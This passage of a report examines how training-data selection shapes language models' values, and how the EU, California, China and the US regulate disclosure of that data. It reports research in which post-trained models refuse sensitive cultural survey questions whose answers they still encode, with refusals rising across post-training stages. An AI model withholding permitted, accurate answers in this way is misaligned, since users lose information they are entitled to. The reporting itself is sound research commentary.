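5*w* / (5*w* + 95) = 0.3

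Multiplying out gives 3.5*w* = 28.5, so *w* is about 8.1. The weight rises steeply with the target share. Giving the view 10% of the training text would take a weight of only 2.1, but giving it 50% would take 19.

The developers could repeat each of the five documents about eight times. For every 100 original documents, the model would then train on the equivalent of 136, so the developers would have to pay for more training or drop text on other subjects. They could instead discard seven-eighths of the documents that don't express the view, or find about 36 new ones that do. New documents would be best, since they would bring new arguments, but they would be hard to find because people who hold the view have published too little.

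Repetition causes other problems. The Olmo team repeated even its best pages at most seven times. A model that keeps seeing the same five essays may memorise their sentences without learning the range of reasons people have for the view. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of particular texts, can make the frequencies in its answers differ from those in the data. The five authors also end up representing everyone who agrees with them. If one of them has eccentric opinions, his share of the text on the subject still rises from 1% to 6%.

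Documents sorted into the wrong category get the same extra weight. The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used had a precision of 86% on migration, so roughly one in seven of its migration labels was wrong. A document can also express several opinions. Someone may argue for both less immigration and higher pensions in one essay, and repeating it would promote both ideas.

Fixing each view's share of the training text offers some protection against propaganda. If a view gets 30% of the text regardless of how much is published, a government can't increase that share by publishing thousands of extra articles. But it could still crowd out other writers who hold the view, and the model would then learn the official version of it.

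### Why shares of text do not fix shares of answers

Even a perfectly weighted corpus would not guarantee that the model gave the view in 30% of its answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly. It used survey questions on which most people in one group gave a different answer from most people in another, such as Democrats and Republicans. The researchers trained three base models on sets of answers in which one group's opinion made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of ten points.

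When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance. If one group's opinion made up 30% of the examples, it made up less than 30% of the answers that agreed with either group. The same was true of the full probabilities the models gave to each answer, so it didn't happen just because a model gives its most likely answer. When the models reasoned before answering, the shares stayed close to those in the data. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the models' answers shifted in the same direction, but making the data more uneven than 70–30 made little further difference. The experiment tested post-training, and the effects of pretraining may differ because few web pages are answers to survey questions.

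The Pile, the pretraining dataset for the older base model Pythia, contains more documents opposing restrictive migration policy than supporting it. Pythia still leaned slightly towards supporting such policy, but many of its responses weren't valid answers, so this is weak evidence of an opinion.

Later training changes the proportions again. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with surveys from several countries, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from American respondents was 0.37 before post-training and 0.53 afterwards. For Gemma 7B, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Almost all the other models they tested moved in the same direction. The base models weren't a good match to begin with, since Japanese respondents' answers were closer to Americans' (a distance of 0.26) than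 either base model's were.

### Do values belong in post-training?

Some people would leave the pretraining corpus unchanged, so that the model learns what people have said, including what is wrong or offensive, and use post-training to determine how it behaves. This would be easier, since post-training is much quicker and a team can revise a few thousand example answers more easily than trillions of tokens.

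Post-training changes the values that models express. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares base models with post-trained versions from the same generation, and reports that post-training narrows the range of values in their answers and shifts the centre of that range. The direction of the shift varies from model to model, so the developer's choices at this stage must matter.

Post-training can also hide things that a model has learned. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models with surveys of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It paid special attention to 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as gay rights, domestic violence and religious tolerance. When a model refused to answer one of these, the team looked at the probabilities it was giving to the permitted answers.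 They scored the result from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning a match with the country's average survey answer.

The answers that models withheld scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that post-training stops a model from expressing knowledge it still has. In one Olmo model, the refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over three stages of post-training, while the answers it did give became slightly more accurate. The team could also switch refusals on and off by altering a model's internal activity, and with refusals off, the model gave the answer to which it had assigned the highest probability.

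The gap of 0.028 is small, though, and it disappeared on average when the team used a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. The evidence that the knowledge comes from pretraining is also indirect, because the team analyzed how internal activity represents each country only in post-trained models, with no base model for comparison.

In the same study, models often refused to answer 11 of the 29 questions but were fairly accurate when they did answer. On another nine, mostly about equality between men and women, they answered readily but got the country's opinion wrong. Post-training can remove refusals, but it can't fix these wrong answers, which the researchers expect only training data from the region would correct. Language caused a similar problem. When the questions were in Arabic, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries two-thirds of the time. ALLaM, a model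 trained specifically for Arabic, did so for only 23% of questions.

Matching survey results on these subjects would sometimes mean reproducing majority hostility to gay people, which conflicts with a standard based on rights. The conflict is less severe when a model reports an opinion without adopting it. Models in the study refused less often and were more accurate when asked how an average person from a country would respond than when told to imagine being that person. Removing all hostile text from the training data would make such reports less accurate.

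Ceron and colleagues also found signs that political leanings form before post-training. Olmo's base model already leaned the same way as the finished versions on all eight kinds of policy. The correlation between the stances in its training text and those in its answers was about 0.91 for the base model and 0.96 after training on example answers. A correlation across only eight policies can't prove that the text caused the answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and concludes that post-training made the model more neutral on the surface but left its partisan structure intact.

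Post-training isn't a neutral place to put values either. In Olmo's example answers, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, compared with less than two to one in the pretraining corpus. Liu and colleagues found that later training doesn't reliably undo a preference. A second round of training on balanced example answers removed one, but training on balanced pairs of better and worse answers left it nearly unchanged.

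The objection therefore holds for behaviour, such as whether a chatbot presents several sides or volunteers an opinion, but not for knowledge of what people think and why, which a model has to get from text. Ziems and colleagues similarly argue that developers should deal with human values at every stage of building a model, including the choice of data.

### Leaving the choice to developers

Someone has to choose a standard, and at present developers do. One argument for leaving the choice to them is speed. Building a corpus involves dozens of cut-offs, such as the permitted length of a document, which teams adjust after testing many small models, and no public body could vote on each one. That is a good reason not to consult the public on these cut-offs, but it applies less to whether to weight opinions by population, which a developer might reconsider once a year.

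Another argument is that competition will produce variety, because if one company's model neglects religious conservatives or trade unionists, a rival can serve them better. So far there is little sign of this in open pretraining corpora. Ceron and colleagues chose three model families whose corpora didn't overlap, and found that the corpora leaned in the same direction on all eight kinds of policy, with an average correlation of 0.96. Commercial corpora may vary more, but customers can't choose between them on that basis while companies keep them secret. The similarity also suggests that ordinary filtering affects political balance less than critics might fear, since filtering changed how strongly a corpus leaned on some issues but not the direction.

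The most serious argument against government involvement is that a government with power over training data could remove its critics from every model at once. Evidence from China suggests that state control of the media already makes chatbots' answers more favourable to the state. Leaving the choice of data to several independent companies is safer than giving it to one ministry. But the public can have some influence without officials picking documents. For instance, Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their corpora contain, so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to its data. They don't ask for politically neutral corpora, which they consider impossible.

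The case against developers' discretion is that very few people exercise it, and the people affected cannot see or contest the decisions. Most users have little influence over how companies design these systems, as Ziems and colleagues observe, but a company's owner may have a great deal.

### Elon Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling in gaps and removing mistakes. The company would then retrain Grok on the result because, he said, there was "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge*). Musk had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" (The Decoder). He also invited users of X to contribute "divisive facts" for training, meaning statements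 that were politically incorrect but, in his view, true (Business Today, 2025).

These statements of intent don't establish that xAI ever trained a model on a corpus rewritten in this way. In February 2025, however, an xAI employee had already instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said that nobody had authorised it.

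Musk was appealing to accuracy, a standard many developers use in some form. Web pages contain a lot of errors, and other companies also train on text that models have rewritten. But Musk's plan would have relied on Grok to classify claims as true or false, and Grok had been trained largely on the data he called garbage. When Grok's output contradicted the established press, someone at xAI would have had to decide which was right, and Musk had already criticized the press. On immigration, rewriting the corpus might correct a wrong figure for border crossings, or it might delete a sound study of migrants' wages because its finding resembled something in a newspaper. The study's author could not appeal the deletion, or even learn of it, unless xAI published both versions of the corpus.

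## What do laws require of developers when they choose training data?

Laws in the European Union and California require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but leave the choice of lawful material to them. If xAI trained Grok on a rewritten corpus, it would have to publish a summary, but neither law would stop it from deleting a sound study of migrants' wages. Chinese rules specify what developers must keep out of a corpus, and companies account for their data to officials, not to the public. In the United States, a presidential order of July 2025 against "woke AI" also sets rules about content, but they apply to the answers of models that federal agencies buy.

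### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Open-weight models aren't exempt. Providers must use the form published in July 2025 with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, but not the web pages a chatbot looks up to answer a question, unless the model learns from them.

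| Part of the form | What the developer must give |
|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Provider and model | Names, contact details, EU release date, and any earlier model it was built from |
| 1.3 Overall data | Types of content, size within one of three ranges, latest collection date, languages, and regional or demographic characteristics if readily available |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
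| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether rightsholders licensed any, and the names of other private datasets if publicly known |
| 2.3 Crawled websites | Crawlers' names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the developer used conversations or data from its other services, and which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any, and which models wrote it |
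| 2.6 Other sources | A description of, for example, scanned books or examples labelled by people |
| 3.1 Copyright | How the developer respected rightsholders' opt-outs |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of the measures taken to remove it |

The list of domains is the most useful field for finding out whose views a model learned from. A reader could search it for a state broadcaster, a regional newspaper or a church. Small companies may list only 5% of their domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

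But the list covers only what the developer crawled itself or had others crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset on the form, so a developer who uses it has to name it but doesn't have to list the websites in it. Even a complete list would miss a lot of propaganda, because most of the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues traced had spread to other sites.

Other fields are vague by design. Developers report the amount of text as under 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion, so Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus of 5.9 billion. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used, so a developer who used Wikipedia as sparingly as the Olmo team did in pretraining wouldn't have to name it. Developers must disclose synthetic text,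 but not the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". xAI could try to argue that a corpus corrected by Grok had merely been cleaned.

### What the form leaves out

The form doesn't require developers to explain how they selected their data. In the section on illegal content, they describe blocklists and classifiers for material such as child abuse images and terrorist propaganda. According to the instructions, these measures "do not include data selection practices", such as filtering to make a model more capable. A developer can therefore fill in every field without mentioning its quality filter, the reference texts used to build it, or how heavily it weighted each source.

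The European Commission left these things out on purpose. The Act describes the summary as "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and the notice explains that the form protects confidential information about "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce legal rights, especially copyright. A novelist, for example, needs to know whether a company used her book, and the book's share of the corpus matters less to her claim.

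The notice also mentions non-discrimination and cultural diversity, which businesses could protect better if they knew how diverse a model's data was. The form serves this purpose less well. If a developer used C4's blocklist, which removed news about gay people along with pornography, the summary would show that the developer used Common Crawl and that the text was mostly English, but it could omit the removals. Developers may volunteer more, as the Polish project SpeakLeash did when it used an optional field to explain that the data for its Bielik model concentrated on Polish and EU law and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

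Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the form for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures for size, composition and provenance. Exact figures would show how much of a corpus came from sources such as news sites or scientific papers, but not what the filters had removed from each.

### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading public summaries of the content used to train general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It divides the summary form into 242 checks, such as whether a contact address is present or a description is clear. An evaluator scores each check as 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. A second person verifies the scores. Averaging the weighted scores gives two grades,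 one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it).

The grades measure the quality of a summary, which isn't quite the same as compliance with the law. The researchers treat optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a summary that meets the legal minimum loses marks. They also drop questions that don't apply. Bria AI trains only on licensed data, and the form has few questions about such data. Its summary scored 95% for usefulness in the first round. The researchers set the weights by their own judgement and acknowledge that they hadn't yet tested the method with developers, rightsholders or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

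By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and had graded 64 of them. The table shows a selection.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
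| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Pleias and the Swiss team built their models to be open and have fewer commercial secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google, so they lose little by answering fully. Their grades show that a developer can complete the form well if it wants to, but not that a large company could do so without revealing commercial secrets. NVIDIA's B suggests that a commercial developer can do somewhat better than most of the leading laboratories have.

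Some of the low marks were unrelated to secrecy. In its document for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues, who assessed the document, weren't sure Microsoft meant it as the required summary, because it had a different title and left out the section on user data.

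### Websites, crawlers and abuse images

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes flaws in the summaries available on 7 August. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but Anthropic's summary gave no information about domains that might have helped settle whether it had done so.

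Most providers said they used Common Crawl without specifying which archives. Anyone can inspect these archives, so naming them would let outsiders check for particular websites with almost no effort from the developer. Some companies, including Mistral, also hadn't named their crawlers, and website owners need a crawler's name to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, without saying whether it used them for the model in question.

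xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material, or any comparable measure, in the section on illegal content. This doesn't prove that xAI trained on such images or failed to filter them. But other developers have found abuse images in data from the public web, and former victims allege in a lawsuit that xAI trained on pictures of them. A sentence about comparing images with lists of known material would have revealed no trade secret.

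### Missing summaries and the AI Office

The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary and don't have one. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. The lab calls its analysis preliminary, and companies could dispute some of the entries. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modified version of Luna, it might not need its own. The Commission lets developers use one summary for several models if the content would be identical and the summary names each model.

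Companies were slow to comply. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. In January 2026 Blankvoort's team searched for summaries from six leading companies and found none. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv, a news site covering the EU, that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any. The lab counted 39 summaries when enforcement began in August and 80 four months later. Much of that increase is probably due to fear of fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

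Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission, a company that can't recover information about an older model must state what is missing and justify the gap. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers who hadn't published the form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. She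 didn't name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among those contacted.

A company that ignores a request from the AI Office can expect a second request and then a fine. The AI Office can also order corrections to a company's summary of its training data. It has ruled out checking whether developers used particular works, so it could miss an error about an individual book in an otherwise complete summary.

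### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since January 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a newsletter's account of the law and the dispute over it, goes through what developers must post on their websites:

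1. where the datasets came from or who owns them
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. how many data points there are, if necessary as a range or an estimate
4. what kinds of data they are
5. whether any of it is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
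9. whether the developer cleaned or processed it, and why
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The ninth item goes further than anything in the European form because it requires developers to give a reason for processing data, which includes using a quality filter or a toxicity classifier. A frank answer might be "We removed pages containing any of 400 words because we didn't want the model to write pornography, and we know that this also removed health advice." But the law calls for a high-level summary, so a developer can probably write that it filtered for quality and safety and give no further detail.

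OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The company began collecting data around 2018, according to the disclosure. xAI's disclosure uses similarly broad groups. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings might find a type of source and a range of dates to investigate, but the law doesn't entitle her to a searchable list of works. The disclosures are even less useful for learning which political or religious views the data contains, since "public material" could include any mixture of them.

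AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. A legislative analysis expected the state to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both the European and Californian requirements partly to academics who campaigned for a "nutrition facts" label for AI. A food label lists ingredients in order of weight, so a shopper can see that a jam contains more sugar than fruit, but neither law requires developers to report how much each source contributed to training after filtering and repetition.

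### xAI's challenge

xAI has sued to block AB 2013, in a case called *xAI v. Bonta* after California's attorney general. Its first argument concerns property. xAI contends that information about its datasets is a trade secret, and that forcing the company to publish it amounts to taking private property, which the US Constitution forbids without compensation. xAI has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

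xAI's other main argument is that the state is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. xAI also considers AB 2013 too vague for a company to know how much it must disclose.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like many that sellers must make, and that courts should judge them by a more lenient standard. Its lawyers add that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state's July 2026 brief, quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, calls transparency "an important governmental interest". The Knight Institute, which usually argues for free speech, supports California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)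 argues that large technology companies control what the public can find out about AI systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI, one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must obey the law in the meantime. The court's decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so the constitutional questions may take much longer to resolve.

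The trade-secret argument looks weak against the general disclosures companies have published, because a rival gains little from knowing that OpenAI uses public material and synthetic data. The argument would be stronger against a law that demanded filter cut-offs and the weight of each source, which a rival could more easily use to copy a developer's methods. The public would also learn the most about value choices from those details. If California wins because the summaries it requires reveal so little, the ruling won't establish that a state can demand anything more informative.

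### How China defines unacceptable data

Chinese law focuses first on what the data contains. Seven government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to research or to systems that a company uses only internally.

Providers must uphold "core socialist values", twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. They include prosperity, democracy, equality, the rule of law, patriotism and honesty. Most of these are widely accepted, so the requirement's practical meaning comes from what the Measures forbid. Services may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or promotes separatism. The same article forbids terrorist material, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information.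 It also requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other characteristics when they select training data and design algorithms.

Another article requires developers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and take effective steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An earlier draft required developers to guarantee these qualities. The government softened the wording after a public consultation, which was sensible because nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true.

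China says its rules are meant to encourage the healthy development of AI, protect national security and the public interest, and safeguard citizens' rights. Some of these aims are the same as in Europe, where developers also have good reason to remove terrorist material, but the two differ in who can contest the definitions. Chinese law lists criticism that damages the nation's image alongside incitement to ethnic hatred, and the officials who decide what counts as damage answer to the Communist Party, which is often the target of such criticism.

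### The 5% rule

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these principles into procedures. It took effect in November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators assess services against its requirements before public release, so a company that ignored it would struggle to launch a chatbot.

Before collecting data from a source, a developer must examine a sample, and may not collect from the source if more than 5% of the sample is unlawful or harmful. After collection, the developer must check again, and may not train on the source if it exceeds the same limit. Developers also may not use material that Chinese law requires internet companies to block. Those who use foreign sources should combine them sensibly with domestic ones.

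"Unlawful or harmful" refers to categories in China's rules for online content, which include subversion, insults to revolutionary heroes and martyrs, misleading headlines, and celebrity gossip. The standard's appendix lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringements of personal rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine.

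The limit applies to whole sources, so it can exclude far more acceptable text than a filter that removes one document at a time. Suppose a forum has 1,000,000 posts and 60,000 of them fall into a forbidden category. The forum is over the limit, so the developer also loses the other 940,000 posts, including any about cooking, illness or school exams. A forum with 40,000 such posts passes, and the developer then has to filter those out with keywords, classifiers and human checks. Forums where people argue about politics are the most likely to fail, and developers then lose much of what their users wrote about other subjects. Website owners already face censorship, and the limit gives those who want to avoid exclusion another reason to delete criticism.

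The 2024 document also required people to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished corpus, at least 96% of which had to be acceptable. It required tests of the model's answers too, including whether it refused forbidden questions and whether it refused too many permitted ones about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer couldn't pass simply by making its chatbot avoid politics.

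Chinese inspectors can require a company to explain the source, size and type of its training data and its rules for labelling examples, but these explanations go to the government. The public can see the names of registered services. Chinese readers can therefore learn from published rules which kinds of opinion a developer must keep out, but very little about what any company's corpus contains. The European form does roughly the opposite, telling readers more about what a corpus contains than about which opinions are kept out. Chinese developers who sell in Europe must satisfy both systems, and by December 2026 DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax had published European summaries.

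### An official corpus

The Chinese government also helps supply approved text. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which the national internet regulator supervises, released the first part of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. It held more than 100 million items, or about 50 billion tokens. The association presented it as a response to a shortage of good Chinese training data. The shortage is real, since Chinese makes up a small share of most large web corpora.

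In 2024 the Financial Times examined the collection and found that it drew heavily on regulations, policy documents and state media. One file mentioned Xi Jinping more than 86,000 times. Developers have a legal incentive to use the collection, because a source from a body under the regulator is unlikely to fail the regulator's tests.

The collection's fifty billion tokens are less than 1% of what Olmo 3 used in pretraining, so it can't replace a web crawl. It could still influence a model if developers repeated it or saved it for the end of training, since scripted Chinese news shifted a Llama model's answers when researchers added it late. There is no public information on how many companies use the collection or how much weight they give it.

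An official corpus raises the share of the government's own writing in the training data, whereas a ban removes some opinions and leaves the rest of the web in its usual proportions. A government could do this in ways most people would support, such as releasing court records or texts in a minority language. The public can judge the result only if the government publishes the corpus, as China did in this case, and developers disclose how they used it. Chinese law doesn't require developers to disclose this publicly.

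### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the order Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and should be politically neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

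The order applies to a model's outputs and doesn't specify which documents a training corpus must include or leave out. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results. The order requires officials to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, and it gives the public no right to see what vendors disclose. It also doesn't apply to the companies' sales to private customers, although a company may not want to maintain two versions of a model.

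A government that names one set of ideas as dogma isn't neutral about them. A company that wants federal contracts could respond by changing its training data, but it is more likely to change post-training or the model's instructions, which is cheaper. An agency that tests only the model's answers couldn't tell which of these the company had changed.

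## How could the public take part in choosing training data?

These laws let some rightsholders opt out, but otherwise give ordinary people no say in what a corpus contains. A few projects have gone further. Speakers of many languages chose sources for a large open model, a Māori broadcaster decides who may train on its recordings, and researchers in Switzerland and the Netherlands have used public money to build corpora with published rules. In 2023 Anthropic also trained a chatbot on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write, though it didn't change the pretraining corpus.

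### Language communities and the ROOTS corpus

BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, built the ROOTS corpus and used it to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters released in 2022. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources of about 62% of the text, and the rest came from a filtered web crawl.

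Participants nominated a source by filling in an online form about its languages, location, owner, licence and any personal information it contained. The organisers held online events in late 2021, each lasting one to six hours, for African languages, Asian languages, Basque, Latin American Spanish and English. McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources*, report that 41 people submitted sources and that the catalogue had 192 entries by mid-December. It later grew to 252, and participants separately proposed 456 websites to make the sources more geographically varied.

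Nominating a website didn't guarantee that its text would be included in the training data. BigScience took the nominated websites' pages from Common Crawl's archives instead of crawling the sites itself. Of 614 web domains, 48 weren't in the archives and another 27 yielded no ordinary web pages. After the team cleaned the text and dropped every domain with less than two megabytes left, 147 collections remained. A small community's website could easily fail at one of these steps even if a native speaker had recommended it.

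Native speakers also set the filters for the web crawl. A program showed them which pages each cut-off would remove, and they picked the cut-offs for their own language. They also wrote the lists of forbidden words, with instructions to target pornographic spam but not general words about sexuality. The filters removed 5% of the Basque pages and 49% of the Bengali ones. BigScience didn't use the crawl for languages where no native speaker supplied cut-offs. This way of choosing cut-offs may be the most reusable part of the project, because it let people control a filter by looking at examples from a crawl too large to read in full.

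But participation was narrow. Only 11 of the 41 contributors answered a survey afterwards, of whom seven were academics and most had heard of the events through BigScience or its partner organisations. The sources that contributors found were mostly in languages that already have plenty of text. English makes up 30% of ROOTS, while the languages classed as African, such as Swahili and Yoruba, total 0.4 gigabytes, about one part in 4,000. Scarce text explains some of that gap, but McMillan-Major and colleagues also attribute it to the mix of countries and languages among their volunteers. The volunteers also couldn't supply enough text overall. The project was about a third short of the amount its computing budget called for, which is partly why it added the web crawl.

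A ministry or a political movement could also easily dominate an open call with 41 contributors by nominating fifty of its own websites in an afternoon. BigScience had some protection because its members inspected the collections before choosing among them, but that returned the final decision to researchers.

### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs collectively to five iwi (Māori tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. It trains speech-recognition software on recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Its archive goes back to 1990, and Te Hiku has also asked the public for new recordings. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes collecting more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Te Hiku's model transcribes the language with 92% accuracy, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand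 Indigenous Language*. According to The Spinoff, contributors keep ownership of what they give, and the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance.

A few specialists accountable to the community make the daily decisions. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) explain that data and language specialists transcribe and approve recordings before anyone trains a model on them. They can remove offensive material, hold back knowledge that isn't meant for everyone, and stop a finished model from being released.

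The specialists used that power to stop the release of a model that had a lower error rate than the one before it. As the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the software's design changed, the share of words it got wrong fell from 27% to 10%. A new version lowered the error rate again but mishandled the local accent. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "whakarongo" (to listen) as "hakarongo", though they spell it the usual way. The new version sometimes spelt such words as they were pronounced and split them, so that "whakamua" (forward) became "haka mua", which makes no sense. The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of added English speech, in which an *h* sound is normally spelt with an *h*. Adding about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech, and over 500 hours of synthetic audio that switched between languages, solved the problem.

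An engineer who looked only at the average error rate would have released that model. It took someone who knew the dialect and the people who speak it to recognize that the fault mattered.

Te Hiku has also negotiated for other people's recordings. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, announced in *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) that it would let Te Hiku train on part of its archive, the first time it had allowed such a use. The national audiovisual archive, which looks after the recordings, first held an online meeting and spoke directly with individuals and iwi. The three organisations then agreed that nobody would profit from the access, that Te Hiku would receive only unrestricted recordings already broadcast and wouldn't reuse them in other ways, and that someone would review how well the tools handled dialects and old names.

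This kind of care gets harder as a collection grows. One person working full time could listen to 5,000 hours of speech in two and a half years. Spending one minute on each of the 3.15 billion web documents in Dolma 3's final mix would take the same person about 26,000 years. Te Hiku's licence binds only those who get recordings from Te Hiku, so it can't stop a crawler from collecting Māori text that someone has posted elsewhere.

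### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective tries to offer similar control to many groups at once. It is an online marketplace that grew out of Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record speech in hundreds of languages for anyone to use. Some volunteers began to ask who benefited when large AI companies used open data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). Some still wanted everything open, while others wanted more control or payment.

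On the new platform, the organisation that uploads a dataset decides who may use it and for what. It can allow any use, limit use to research or to certain countries, or charge a fee. A feature also lets uploaders approve each request before anyone can download the data (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). Staff check every organisation and dataset before accepting them, and reject copyrighted material if the uploader doesn't hold the rights.

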